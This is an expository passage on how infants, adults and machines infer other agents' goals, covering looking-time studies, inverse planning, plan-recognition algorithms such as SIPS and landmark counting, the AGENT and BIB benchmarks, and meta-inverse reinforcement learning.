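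In a related experiment, infants of the same age watched an adult hit a cup with her elbow although her hands were free, but they used their own hands instead. However, *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence* notes that no comparison group saw an adult who had to use her elbow. The head-touch result therefore only weakly supports the idea that infants work out why someone chose an odd method. The looking-time studies are better evidence that infants expect actions to be efficient.

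Infants can also infer a goal that nobody reaches. In Andrew Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with a toy, such as pull a small dumbbell apart. When given the toy, they completed the action about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. Infants who saw a mechanical device make the same movements were much less likely to do so. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) argued that infants may learn from such displays which parts of a toy matter, without working out what the adult wanted. The result with the mechanical device is evidence against that, though infants may pay less attention to a machine.

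Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 infants of 18 months the chance to help a stranger. In one task, an adult hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In the control version, he threw the peg down on purpose. The peg ended up on the floor both times, but infants mostly returned it when he seemed to want it back. Infants helped more than in the control version in six of ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. Researchers still disagree about why infants help, but to help in the right version, these infants had to distinguish an accident from a deliberate act.

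### Adults watching a maze

Looking times show that something surprised an infant, but not how probable each goal seemed, which adults can rate numerically. Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with 16, 16 and 23 people from a pool of volunteers at MIT. In the first, people watched a dot, which they were told was an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. When the animation stopped partway, they rated how likely each goal was.

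Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle and others had a wall with a gap. People compared the dot's path with the other paths it could have taken. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, they thought it less likely to be heading for B, because going through the gap would have been a shorter way to B. The same path around a solid wall did not make them think B less likely.

The researchers compared these ratings with three inverse planning models, which differed in the kinds of goal they allowed, and with a shortcut that uses only the latest step and predicts whichever goal lies in that direction. In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the goal was at an earlier point. In the third, they saw example paths and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect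 match.

| Model | Judging during the path | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut does nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because the latest step and the whole path usually suggest the same goal. But when the latest step fit A and B equally well, people who had seen the dot avoid the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the shortcut the two were about equally likely.

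Allowing the goal to change explains how observers can use the whole path and still revise their guess quickly. Suppose an observer gives odds of 64 to 1 that someone wants the cup rather than the book, and the person then takes a step towards the book. With the likelihoods used earlier, 0.1 for the cup and 0.8 for the book, a model with one fixed goal still gives the cup a probability of 0.89. If there is a 25% chance that the person switches goals before each step, the possible switch lowers the probability of the cup from 0.98 to 0.74, and the step towards the book then lowers it to 0.26.

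In the third experiment, people had to decide whether a bend in the dot's path was deliberate. They predicted a detour on the new route if the dot had earlier gone far off the direct route, and were more confident if it had passed through the same spot from different starting points. Similarly, someone who walks home through the market once may have wandered there, but someone who goes there from work, from the doctor's and from a meeting probably wants to buy something.

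These correlations are high, but the task was easier than inferring goals in ordinary life. People knew they were watching an agent, and in the first two experiments the possible goals were marked on the screen. No single model fits all three experiments well. The researchers also adjusted each model's settings to fit the ratings, though they checked the fit on held-out data. The study is good evidence that adults judge actions roughly as an inverse planner would, but it doesn't show how they decide which kinds of goal to consider.

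### Why a few examples can be enough

If a path through a maze turns away from a possible goal, that can be evidence against the goal. But often a learner sees only examples that fit a broad goal and a narrow one equally well. Joshua Tenenbaum (2000) studied this problem in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. People see a few accepted numbers and judge which others the program would accept.

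After seeing only the number 16 as an example, people consider many possible rules, including even numbers, powers of two and numbers close to 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are nearly certain that the rule is powers of two. All four numbers also fit the rule "even numbers", but if that were the rule, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four to be powers of two.

Tenenbaum's size principle measures that coincidence. Write |h| for how many numbers a rule h accepts. If each example is a random pick from those numbers, then n examples have the probability

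P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

provided that h accepts all of them, and zero otherwise. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, and six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example therefore favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8.3. Four examples favour it by 8.3 multiplied by itself four times, which is about 4,800. Even if someone considered "even numbers" nine times as probable at the start, the probability of powers of two compared with even numbers would be 0.48 after the first example and 0.998 after the fourth.

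The prior still matters. Only five numbers fit the rule "powers of two except 32", so the same four examples are about twice as likely under it as under "powers of two". People reject it because they considered it so unlikely before seeing any numbers.

The same calculation works for goals. Suppose a shelf holds twelve mugs, three of them red, and someone takes a red one on each of three mornings, putting it back every evening. Someone who would be happy with any mug would do this with probability (3/12)³, or 1 in 64, while someone who wanted a red mug would do it every time. The three choices therefore make the odds that the person wants a red mug 64 times higher, although they are also consistent with being happy with any mug.

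This inference depends on how the examples arose. If the other nine mugs were in the dishwasher, the person could only have taken a red one, so the three mornings would provide no evidence either way. The size principle also can't distinguish between two goals that always pick out the same object, such as "the cup" and "the thing on the left".

In *Showing versus Doing*, Mark Ho and colleagues (2016) tested whether people choose helpful examples when they teach. Participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants only had to do the task, while others had to show an observer how the tiles worked. The second group chose paths that revealed more about the tiles, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned the rewards better from those paths.

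Suppose there are orange, purple and blue tiles, and each colour may be safe or unsafe. That makes eight possible combinations, and a path over plain tiles may fit them all. A needless detour across orange and purple strongly suggests that both are safe, which leaves two combinations. An observer who knows that the person is teaching can also infer that blue is probably unsafe, since a teacher could easily have crossed a blue tile too. Inferring this about blue would be a mistake if the person had just been wandering.

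### Giving machines the infants' tests

AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) turn the looking-time studies into tests for computer models. A model is given one or more recordings of an agent, then two possible continuations, one expected and one surprising. It scores a point if its measure of surprise is higher for the surprising continuation, so guessing gives 50%.

AGENT uses 3D animations in which simple shapes move past walls, ramps and gaps. Its four scenarios cover preferences for objects, efficient movement, hidden obstacles and the link between effort and value. In a hidden-obstacle trial, for example, an agent jumps behind a screen, and the model should score the video as surprising if the screen falls and reveals nothing to jump over. Shu and colleagues had 300 adults rate a sample of the videos and estimated that a single adult gets 91% right.

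The researchers trained a neural network called ToMnet-G on 1,920 trials, all with expected endings. The network compresses the earlier videos into a summary of the agent and predicts its path. It scored 90% when its training covered every kind of trial, 65% when training left out one kind of trial from a scenario, and 71% when training left out a whole scenario. In one of these tests, it got only 5% of the video pairs right because it nearly always rated an agent passing through a wall as less surprising than one taking a sensible route.

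Even the network's 90% score relied partly on shortcuts. In two kinds of preference trial, the agent always moved away from the harder obstacle in the final video. The network scored 100% on those trials, but 57% and 67% on trials where both objects were equally hard to reach. BIPaCK, which combines a planner with a physics simulator, scored 96% overall and still scored 94% in both tests with missing trials. However, both models received exact positions and shapes, and BIPaCK's designers built in the assumption that agents want objects.

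The agents in BIB are flat shapes that move around a grid. Gandhi and colleagues provide 28,000 background episodes for training. Some show an agent crossing the grid to a single object. Others show an agent consistently choosing one of two objects right beside it. The tests combine the two, so an agent has to cross the grid to reach the object it prefers. Each begins with eight recordings of the agent.

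The researchers trained three networks on 80% of the background episodes. Two predicted the agent's next action and one predicted the next video frame. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, later tried a Bayesian model with a built-in planner. It estimates each agent's preferences and efficiency separately. If such a model starts by treating two objects as equally likely choices, seeing an agent choose the same one eight times raises the predicted probability that the agent will choose it again from 50% to 90%. For a new agent, the prediction returns to 50%.

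Stojnić and colleagues then showed videos from BIB to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In a preregistered experiment, 58 infants did at least one of six tasks and 32 did all six. The table compares five of the tasks.

| What the task tests | Three networks | Bayesian model | Did infants look longer at the unexpected outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wants an object, not a place | 26%, 48%, 48% | 99.7% | Yes (p = 0.049) |
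| Preferences belong to one agent | 49%, 48%, 50% | 99.2% | No |
| Agent may choose differently if its object is walled off | 77%, 82%, 74% | 99.7% | No |
| Agent takes a direct path once an obstacle has gone | 94%, 93%, 99% | 94.9% | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| Agent fetches a key only when it needs one | 67%, 78%, 80% | 98.5% | No |

The networks did well on efficient paths but failed when the objects swapped places. The one that scored 26% had learned to expect the agent to go to the old location, although its training included agents that followed an object from place to place. The other two mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. All three seem to have learned how agents move but not what this particular agent wanted.

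Infants passed only two of the six tasks, and the result for the swap only just reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05. They may have failed some of the others for reasons unrelated to goals. The key, for instance, was a tool they had never handled. Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants'. The errors ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while an imaginary observer that was never surprised had an error of 0.14. That observer's error was low partly because the infants' reactions were weak.

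The Bayesian model's near-perfect scores show that a few assumptions about agents are enough to solve these tasks from eight recordings, but not that the model reasons like an infant. On three of the tasks in the table, it gave the answers that BIB's designers expected, while infants showed no such expectation. It also received the positions of objects directly instead of watching the videos.

More recent networks have narrowed the gap. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a video transformer matched infants more closely than earlier networks did, although their analysis of its errors was less favourable. However, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) says that AI models often expect agents to go to places, whereas infants expect them to go to objects.

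These scores do not show how the large pretrained models of 2025 and 2026 would do, and scores for those models on AGENT or BIB do not seem to be available. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives some indication for slightly older models that process images and text, using a different test of over 300 tasks based on psychology experiments. The models did well at recognising intentions but poorly at working out how a scene looks to someone else.

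### What people bring to the first example

Shu and colleagues conclude that training a model on AGENT's videos alone will not work, and that it also needs knowledge from its design or from other data. People already have this kind of knowledge. They know that solid things block each other, so a detour around a wall needs no further explanation. They expect effort to have a purpose, so a detour with no visible obstacle suggests a hidden one or a second goal. Adults also rely on their knowledge of objects when they play an unfamiliar video game.

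Expecting people to act efficiently is useful because a single movement can then be evidence against many goals at once. It also leads to errors when its assumptions fail, as with the person who did not know that the cup had moved.

Psychologists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Stojnić and colleagues describe one account in which infants have a unified set of abstract concepts about agents, another in which they understand mental states from early on, and a third in which they learn about actions by performing them. If the third account is right, infants have learned from months of reaching for things before they see the eight recordings in BIB, so comparing those recordings with a network's 28,000 episodes leaves out most of the infants' training. Gandhi and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether infants would do better on BIB if they also watched some of the background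 episodes.

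## Can a machine infer a goal by comparing actions with plans?

A programmer can give a machine some of this knowledge directly. In automated planning, a branch of AI, a domain model describes what can be true of the world, which actions are available, what each action requires and changes, and how much time or other resources it uses. Given this model, a starting situation and a goal, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal using few resources. With a domain model and a planner, a machine can recognise goals by inverse planning, without earlier demonstrations.

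### What it costs to fit the observations

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) started with a yes-or-no test for each goal on a list. A planner finds the most efficient plan for the goal, then the most efficient plan that also contains the observed actions in the right order, with any number of unseen actions between them. If the two plans are equally efficient, the goal stays on the list. If including the observed actions makes the plan less efficient, the program removes the goal, because someone pursuing it efficiently would have acted differently.

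An ordinary planner has no input for observations, so Ramírez and Geffner rewrite them as extra goals. Each observed action gets a marker that becomes true only when the agent carries out that action after all the earlier observed ones. A plan that makes every marker true must therefore contain the whole observed sequence.

In one example, six lettered blocks stand in a tower, and the agent may want to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. Each word takes at least 14 actions. The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and later pick T up from the table. Only "tray" can still be finished in a total of 14 actions. T belongs at the bottom of "yeast" and does not appear in "year", so for either word it could have stayed on the table.

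This test removes the true goal as soon as the agent wastes a step. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a probability. For each goal G and observed sequence O, the planner finds the cheapest plan that contains O, with cost c(G, O), and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost c(G, not O). The difference is

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

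and the likelihood of the observations is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

This is the noisy-rational assumption applied to whole plans instead of single steps. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior.

Suppose a person crosses an open room with square floor tiles, and each step to a neighbouring tile costs 1. The cup is three tiles straight ahead, and the book is three tiles ahead and two to the right. The person steps forward, then right. The calculation below uses β = 1 and equal priors.

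| Observed so far | Goal | Cheapest plan that fits | Cheapest plan that does not | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Cup | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Forward | Book | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Forward, right | Cup | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Forward, right | Book | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The step forward favours the cup because avoiding it would have made the walk to the cup two steps longer, whereas a person going to the book could just as well have gone right first. The yes-or-no test would not detect this difference, since a step forward does not lengthen the route to either object. After the turn, that test would rule out the cup entirely, while the newer method still gives the cup a probability of 0.19 because the turn could have been a mistake.

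That tolerance matters on longer paths. In an example with six possible goals on an 11-by-11 grid, an agent wanders towards goal E along a path that doesn't match a shortest route to any of them, so the yes-or-no test would reject all six. With probabilities, the leading goals are A, B and C at first, then C and D after seven steps, and E alone after eleven.

The method considers only the optimal plan of each kind, a simplification that Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge. In the tiled room, the book can be reached by ten shortest routes, three of which begin with a step forward and a step right. Someone choosing one of the ten at random would start that way 30% of the time, but the method assigns that start a probability of 50%. This error can change the ranking of goals when one goal has many equally good routes and another has few.

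The method is also slow, because it has to solve two planning problems for every goal. Ramírez and Geffner tested it on six domains, including kitchen activities and attacks on computer servers. In Block Words, where the agent spells one of 20 words, the recogniser was given 30% of the actions in a hidden plan. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, the true word always ranked first or tied for first, with an average of 3.25 words in first place, but each inference took about 21 minutes. With a planner that stopped at the first plan it found, each inference took 53 seconds, but the true word was at the top only half of the time.

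### Counting landmarks

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) avoid most of this planning by using landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the cup is in a locked cupboard, anyone who wants it must at some point hold the key, have the cupboard open and hold the cup. If the book is on an open shelf, anyone who wants it must stand at the shelf and hold the book. When the person picks up the key, they have reached one of the three landmarks for the cup and neither of the two for the book.

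The recogniser chooses the goal for which the person has reached the largest share of landmarks. A variant gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share, since fetching a key that opens every cupboard is weak evidence of which cupboard the person wants. The recogniser can find the landmarks for each goal before the person moves, and then only has to count the ones the person reaches.

Counting landmarks is fast, but it doesn't measure how efficient the actions are. In the tiled room, a person can walk around any tile between them and the cup, so none of those tiles is a landmark. The turn to the right, which raised the probability of the book from 0.36 to 0.81, would not change the landmark counts. The method works best where goals require distinctive intermediate steps, such as unlocking a door or clearing a particular block.

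### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

People sometimes make their goal impossible to reach by mistake. Suppose a player in a maze wants a blue gem and uses their first key on the nearest door, without noticing that they needed to collect two other keys beforehand. No plan that contains this mistake can reach the gem, so a method that compares the costs of complete plans would wrongly rule out the gem as the player's goal.

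*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) handles such cases by modelling how the agent plans. Each time the modelled agent plans, it explores future states up to a randomly chosen limit and heads for the most promising one it has found. It plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. An agent like this could easily spend a key just to get closer to the blue gem, so the mistake becomes evidence for the blue gem rather than against it.

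Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), starts with a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent acts, SIPS extends any plan that has run out, then raises the weight of guesses that predicted the action and lowers the others. If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, it can copy them and discard the rest. It can also bring back a discarded goal if the agent now seems close to reaching it.

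The model of planning also affects how the observer interprets backtracking. In one maze, an agent picked up a key, went on, and then returned for a second key that it needed to reach the blue gem. Bayesian IRL treated the return as a random slip and kept assigning a high probability to the yellow gem. SIPS switched to the blue gem, as people did. In a small pilot study with eight people and ten paths, SIPS's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average answers, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

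The same paper compares accuracy and speed. Bayesian IRL has to compute a policy for every goal before it can judge any actions. The ordinary version estimates the value of states sampled evenly from the whole environment. A second version is given the paths it will have to judge and concentrates on the states along them. This would be impossible in live use but is useful for comparison. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

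| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in two domains, because it had not found a useful policy for any goal. Intrusion Detection has around 10³⁰ states, far too many to sample. Taxi has only 125, and there Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate than SIPS by this point in the path. So the main advantage of SIPS in these tests is that it can infer goals in environments too large for Bayesian IRL. After a quarter of the path, SIPS also did better than even the version of Bayesian IRL with advance information in every domain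 except Intrusion Detection.

However, SIPS also had an advantage, because the imperfect paths in this comparison came from the same model of a short-sighted planner that it uses to interpret them, with the same settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested it on paths from five people. In Doors, Keys and Gems, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time on people's paths, compared with 73% on the model's. In Block Words, it did so 73% of the time on people's paths, compared with 87% on the model's. People's behaviour was close enough to the model for the method to work, though with some loss of accuracy in Block Words.

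### Who writes the list of goals?

All of these programs choose from a list of goals that somebody has written. If the person in the tiled room was walking to a window, but the list contains only the cup and the book, the book still gets a probability of 0.81. A high probability may therefore mean only that the other goals on the list fit the person's actions less well.

A longer list of possible goals helps, but each added goal requires more planning. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out that nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell from about 150 to 800 English words. At the speed of Ramírez and Geffner's fast planner, planning for 800 words would take about 35 minutes, even if having more blocks didn't make each plan harder to find.

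The program in the 2024 paper instead generates candidates as it observes the actions. If the agent has stacked I on N and N on K, a simple model of English spelling may suggest "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, that guess loses most of its weight, because someone spelling "pink" would have to take T off again. At each step, the program proposes new words that complete what is on the table, uses a planner to check them against all the actions so far, and keeps only a few. It also divides each new word's weight by the probability of proposing that word, so that a word gains no extra weight just because it is likely to be proposed.

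The researchers tested this on 100 people, each of whom watched eight of 16 scenarios and typed guesses as the towers grew. They measured how far a model's guesses overlapped with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The combined model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and matched people best when it kept two guesses at a time. An exact calculation over every word that the blocks could spell scored 0.31, and the spelling model without a planner scored between 0.30 and 0.32.

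These differences are small, and the researchers tuned the models to resemble people. The overlap between two halves of the participants was only 0.44. Scenarios designed to separate the explanations provide stronger evidence. When the next action would have been an irrational way to spell an obvious word, people did much better than the spelling model, so they were probably reasoning about plans. When the early moves misleadingly suggested "atom" or "custom", people and the model with two guesses both stuck with those words for too long, which an exact calculation would not have done.

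The program no longer has to check every possible goal, but it still draws its guesses from English words, and participants knew that the answer would be an English word. Outside a word game, the program would need a supplied or learned model of which steps tend to go together, such as boiling water and making tea.

### Goals written as programs

A household robot has no equivalent of a word list. Its task might be to put the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a pretrained model that takes in images and text, called a vision-language model, to write candidate goals as short Python programs. Each program takes the objects in a scene and returns instructions for a planner: what to make true, in what order, and under what constraints. The utensils program would pick out the utensils and sort them by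 size, so it would also work in a new scene with different utensils.

The planner then scores each program against the demonstration. A program scores zero if the demonstration violates it. For the rest, the planner generates other ways of doing the same task and estimates how easy each would be to carry out. A detour in the demonstration supports an extra subgoal only if a more direct route would have been better without that subgoal.

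Programs with stricter requirements also score higher when the demonstration meets them. Suppose only one in 50 easy ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps the mug upright throughout. A demonstration that keeps it upright is then about 50 times as probable if the task required an upright mug as if it did not. People choose "powers of two" over "even numbers" by the same reasoning. The vision-language model receives the scores and reports of which constraints or subgoals failed, then writes improved programs for the next round.

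Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on 35 simulated tasks that involve sliding shapes around a table. Twenty-five are mainly spatial, and ten add conditions or counting, such as moving the circles to one corner if there is a triangle and the boxes if there is not. The baseline used the same kind of vision-language model, which revised its own programs without the planner's scores but received a full description of the scene and some suggested plans.

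After one demonstration of a spatial task, the full method succeeded in 30% of new scenes and the baseline in 19%. After three demonstrations, the full method's success rate rose to 59%, but the baseline's rose only to 22%. Extra demonstrations therefore seem to help mainly when a method checks each explanation against all of them. On the ten harder tasks, the full method's success rate after three demonstrations was 24% and the baseline's was 14%.

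The researchers also used a robot arm for four longer tasks, such as sorting coloured blocks into matching bowls and putting the others in a separate container. A person demonstrated each task by remote control in two to four minutes. The method found the correct program for the same three tasks whether it was given one demonstration or three. Its plans succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations fell to 10%, and none of the programs was correct. The best baseline, which left the scene description out of the prompt, was 28 percentage points behind the full method.

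Those success rates are for plans checked in reconstructed scenes. The physical robot did worse because it sometimes missed or dropped objects. Four tasks are also too few to show how often the method would find the right goal in an ordinary home.

Rational Inverse Reasoning comes closer than the other methods to removing the list of candidate goals, since nobody has to write them down. But its programs can use only the relations that the system can detect, such as "in", "on" and "upright", and the robot can only pick up, move and place things. If someone demonstrated wiping a table, the planner could not represent the action, even if the vision-language model recognised it. The model must also propose a correct program in some round, because the planner can choose only among the programs it is given. These proposals also draw on the model's extensive pretraining.

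### Do the tests make recognisers look better than they are?

A recogniser that expects efficient plans will do well on tests made from efficient plans. Ramírez and Geffner took the observations in their 2009 tests from optimal plans. According to Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, almost all later work has used Ramírez and Geffner's problems or a set derived from them. The planners used for these problems have similar search methods, so they tend to produce similar plans. The tests therefore do not check whether a recogniser can identify the same goal from different plans.

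In the 2026 paper, researchers used a planner to generate five plans for each goal. They hid some of the actions in each plan and gave the rest to a landmark recogniser. In one example, the goal was to stack D on R on A on W. With half the actions visible, the recogniser identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

They then counted a goal as recognised only if the program succeeded on at least a set number of its five plans. The table shows the average share of the program's chosen goals that were correct for three settings of that number.

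| Share of actions visible | At least one plan of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

When every action is visible, the choice of plan hardly matters. With only 10% visible, the program rarely recognises a goal from all five plans. The paper's main accuracy measure hides much of this because it also counts each wrong goal the program rejects as a correct answer. With 20 candidates, a program that picks one wrong goal instead of the right one still labels 18 correctly and scores 90%. By that measure, accuracy with 10% of actions visible falls only from 89% under the most lenient of these rules to 76% under the strictest.

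Abdelwahed and colleagues compare those figures with 85% on the old test set and conclude that the recogniser benefited from planner bias. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because requiring success on several plans lowers the score even if no plan is harder than those in the old tests. A program with an independent 80% chance of success on each plan would succeed on all five only 33% of the time. The results show that success on one plan poorly predicts success on others when few actions are visible. To measure the bias itself, the researchers would need to average the scores over all five plans and compare the result with the old score on the same measure. They tested only one recogniser, so the size of the effect is unknown for SIPS and for methods that compare plan costs.

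## Can experience with other tasks make a few demonstrations enough?

A planner can compare goals only after someone has described the world to it. A learner without such a description could draw on how people behaved in other tasks. Someone who has watched hundreds of people fetch things from shelves would guess that the next person reaching for a cup at the left end wants the cup, and would hardly consider that they want whatever is at the left end. Researchers have tried several ways to give machines this kind of experience. Many build on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008.

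### Fitting a reward too closely

Maximum-entropy IRL applies the noisy-rational model to whole trajectories. If R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory τ, the method assumes that a demonstrator produces τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z adds up exp(R) over all possible trajectories. A trajectory that earns 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

The learner looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps a person takes near a hot stove. The log-probability of a demonstration is its weighted feature total minus log Z. When the weights change, the first part changes in proportion to the demonstrator's feature counts, and log Z changes in proportion to the average counts of the trajectories the model would produce. The gradient, which gives the direction in which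 to move the weights, is therefore

demonstrator's feature counts − model's feature counts

If the demonstrator takes one step near the stove and the model takes three on average, the difference is −2, so the learner lowers the stove's weight. The learner stops adjusting the weight when the counts match, which is the condition Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires.

A neural network can replace the weighted sum and learn features from images. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the network using the differences between how often the demonstrator and the model visit each state. But a flexible network can fit a few demonstrations in ways that have little to do with the goal.

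For example, suppose four equally short routes lead to the cup, and a person takes the one along the window in both demonstrations. If the reward depends only on getting the cup, each route has a probability of 1/4 (ignoring longer ones), so the two demonstrations have a probability of 1/16. A network can raise this probability by adding a bonus b for walking along the window, which gives that route a probability of exp(b) / (exp(b) + 3). At b = 5 the route's probability is 0.98, and a larger bonus always fits slightly better, so training keeps increasing the bonus. A robot that learned this reward might take a longer route just to pass the window.

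Earlier methods limited this problem by using a few hand-picked features, which amounts to writing a prior by hand. A learner could instead estimate a prior from other tasks. Suppose people cared about their route in only one earlier task out of 100. The learner then starts with odds of 99 to 1 that only the cup matters. Two walks along the window are evidence of at most 16 to 1 that the person likes the window, so the odds are still at least about 6 to 1 that only the cup matters. After four such walks, the odds could be about 2.6 to 1 that the person likes the window. The prior keeps the learner from inferring an unusual preference too early, but more demonstrations can still reveal one.

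### A starting point for new rewards

Xu and colleagues store the prior in the network's initial weights. Their method, an example of meta-IRL, practises learning rewards on many training tasks. For each one, it splits the demonstrations into two sets. It takes a small number of gradient steps on the first set, then measures how probable the resulting reward makes the second. With θ for the initial weights, α for the step size and L for the loss (minus the log-probability of the demonstrations), one step gives

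φ = θ − α∇L_first(θ)

The method then adjusts θ to reduce the sum of L_second(φ) over all the training tasks. The initial reward doesn't have to be good for any particular task. If people want the cup in half the tasks and the book in the other half, an initial reward that a single step can turn into a reward for either object is better than an average reward, which would value both equally and help with neither task.

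A simplified network illustrates how initial weights can act as a prior. Suppose it gives each feature the weight u × v, with u starting at 0, and training on earlier tasks has set v to 2 for "hand at the cup" and 0.1 for "hand at the left end". A gradient step changes u in proportion to v, so it changes u × v in proportion to v². If the cup stands at the left end in the only demonstration, the evidence for the two features is identical, but the cup feature's weight rises 400 times as much. If someone then moves the cup, the learner will move its hand to the cup's new position instead of the left end.

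The demonstration is still ambiguous. The learner favors the cup as the goal because people in earlier tasks followed an object when it moved. If this person wanted the left end, the same initial weights would lead the learner to the wrong goal.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two image-based domains and report that it needs substantially less data than earlier methods and standard baselines. They assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they tested the method on new tasks of a familiar kind.

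### Recognising a finished task

Some goals are easier to identify from their results than from the actions that lead to them. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) give a robot five images of a finished task, such as a fork to the right of a plate. From these images, the robot has to infer a success classifier, which estimates the probability that a new image also shows the task completed.

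Five images of success are not enough on their own to train a classifier, because one that accepts every image would fit them perfectly. Xie and colleagues therefore train a network on many other tasks with images of both success and failure. In each task, the network adjusts to a few successes and then has to classify other images. If a plate's position varies across successful images while a fork stays on its right, the network can learn that relative positions matter more than absolute ones. For a new task, it needs only the successes, because it has learned from the earlier failures which differences usually matter.

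The robot then uses the classifier's output as a reward. In trying to maximise it, the robot may find images that the classifier accepts by mistake. Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by giving no reward unless the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, which they choose using separate validation tasks.

They applied the method to simulated rope manipulation and navigation, and to arranging objects with a real robot arm. To set a table, the robot can use one classifier for each pair of objects and complete the steps in turn. But the researchers say training is unlikely to help if the tasks involve completely different visual concepts. A final image also can't distinguish goals that differ only in how someone should act, such as whether to carry a glass carefully.

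### Searching among known features

Experience can also let an agent represent a goal as a short list of numbers. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) describes a method for this called BASIS. An agent first practises several tasks with known rewards. It learns features φ that the tasks share and a weight vector w for each task, so that φ · w predicts the reward. It also learns successor features ψ, the discounted totals of φ that it can expect after each action. The value of an action is then ψ · w.

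Suppose the features count red, orange and green fruit. Going left leads to expected totals of 2, 0 and 1, and going right leads to 0, 3 and 0. Someone with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 values going left at 1.6 and going right at 0.6. With β = 1, they go left about 73% of the time. A learner that already knows the totals only has to infer three weights, instead of a reward for every possible image. But the totals depend on what the person does afterwards, so BASIS keeps adjusting ψ as it learns from the demonstrations.

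In one test, the agent had practised picking a single type of fruit in each task. The new demonstrator preferred red fruit 80% of the time and orange 20%. After 100 demonstrations, BASIS predicted rewards more accurately than the other methods did after 1,000. BASIS needed more demonstrations to copy the behaviour. After 10,000, its return was still 15 below the demonstrator's final reward of 40, although it had beaten the other methods' best results with less than a third of the data.

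In a driving simulator, BASIS needed only one demonstration from a new driver to reach a lower reward error than the other methods. The driver combined a speed, a following distance and a lane preference in a way the agent had not practised. However, part of the advantage came from the method's design. A version without earlier practice matched or beat all three comparison methods in the fruit and highway tests, though it did poorly on a more complex roundabout.

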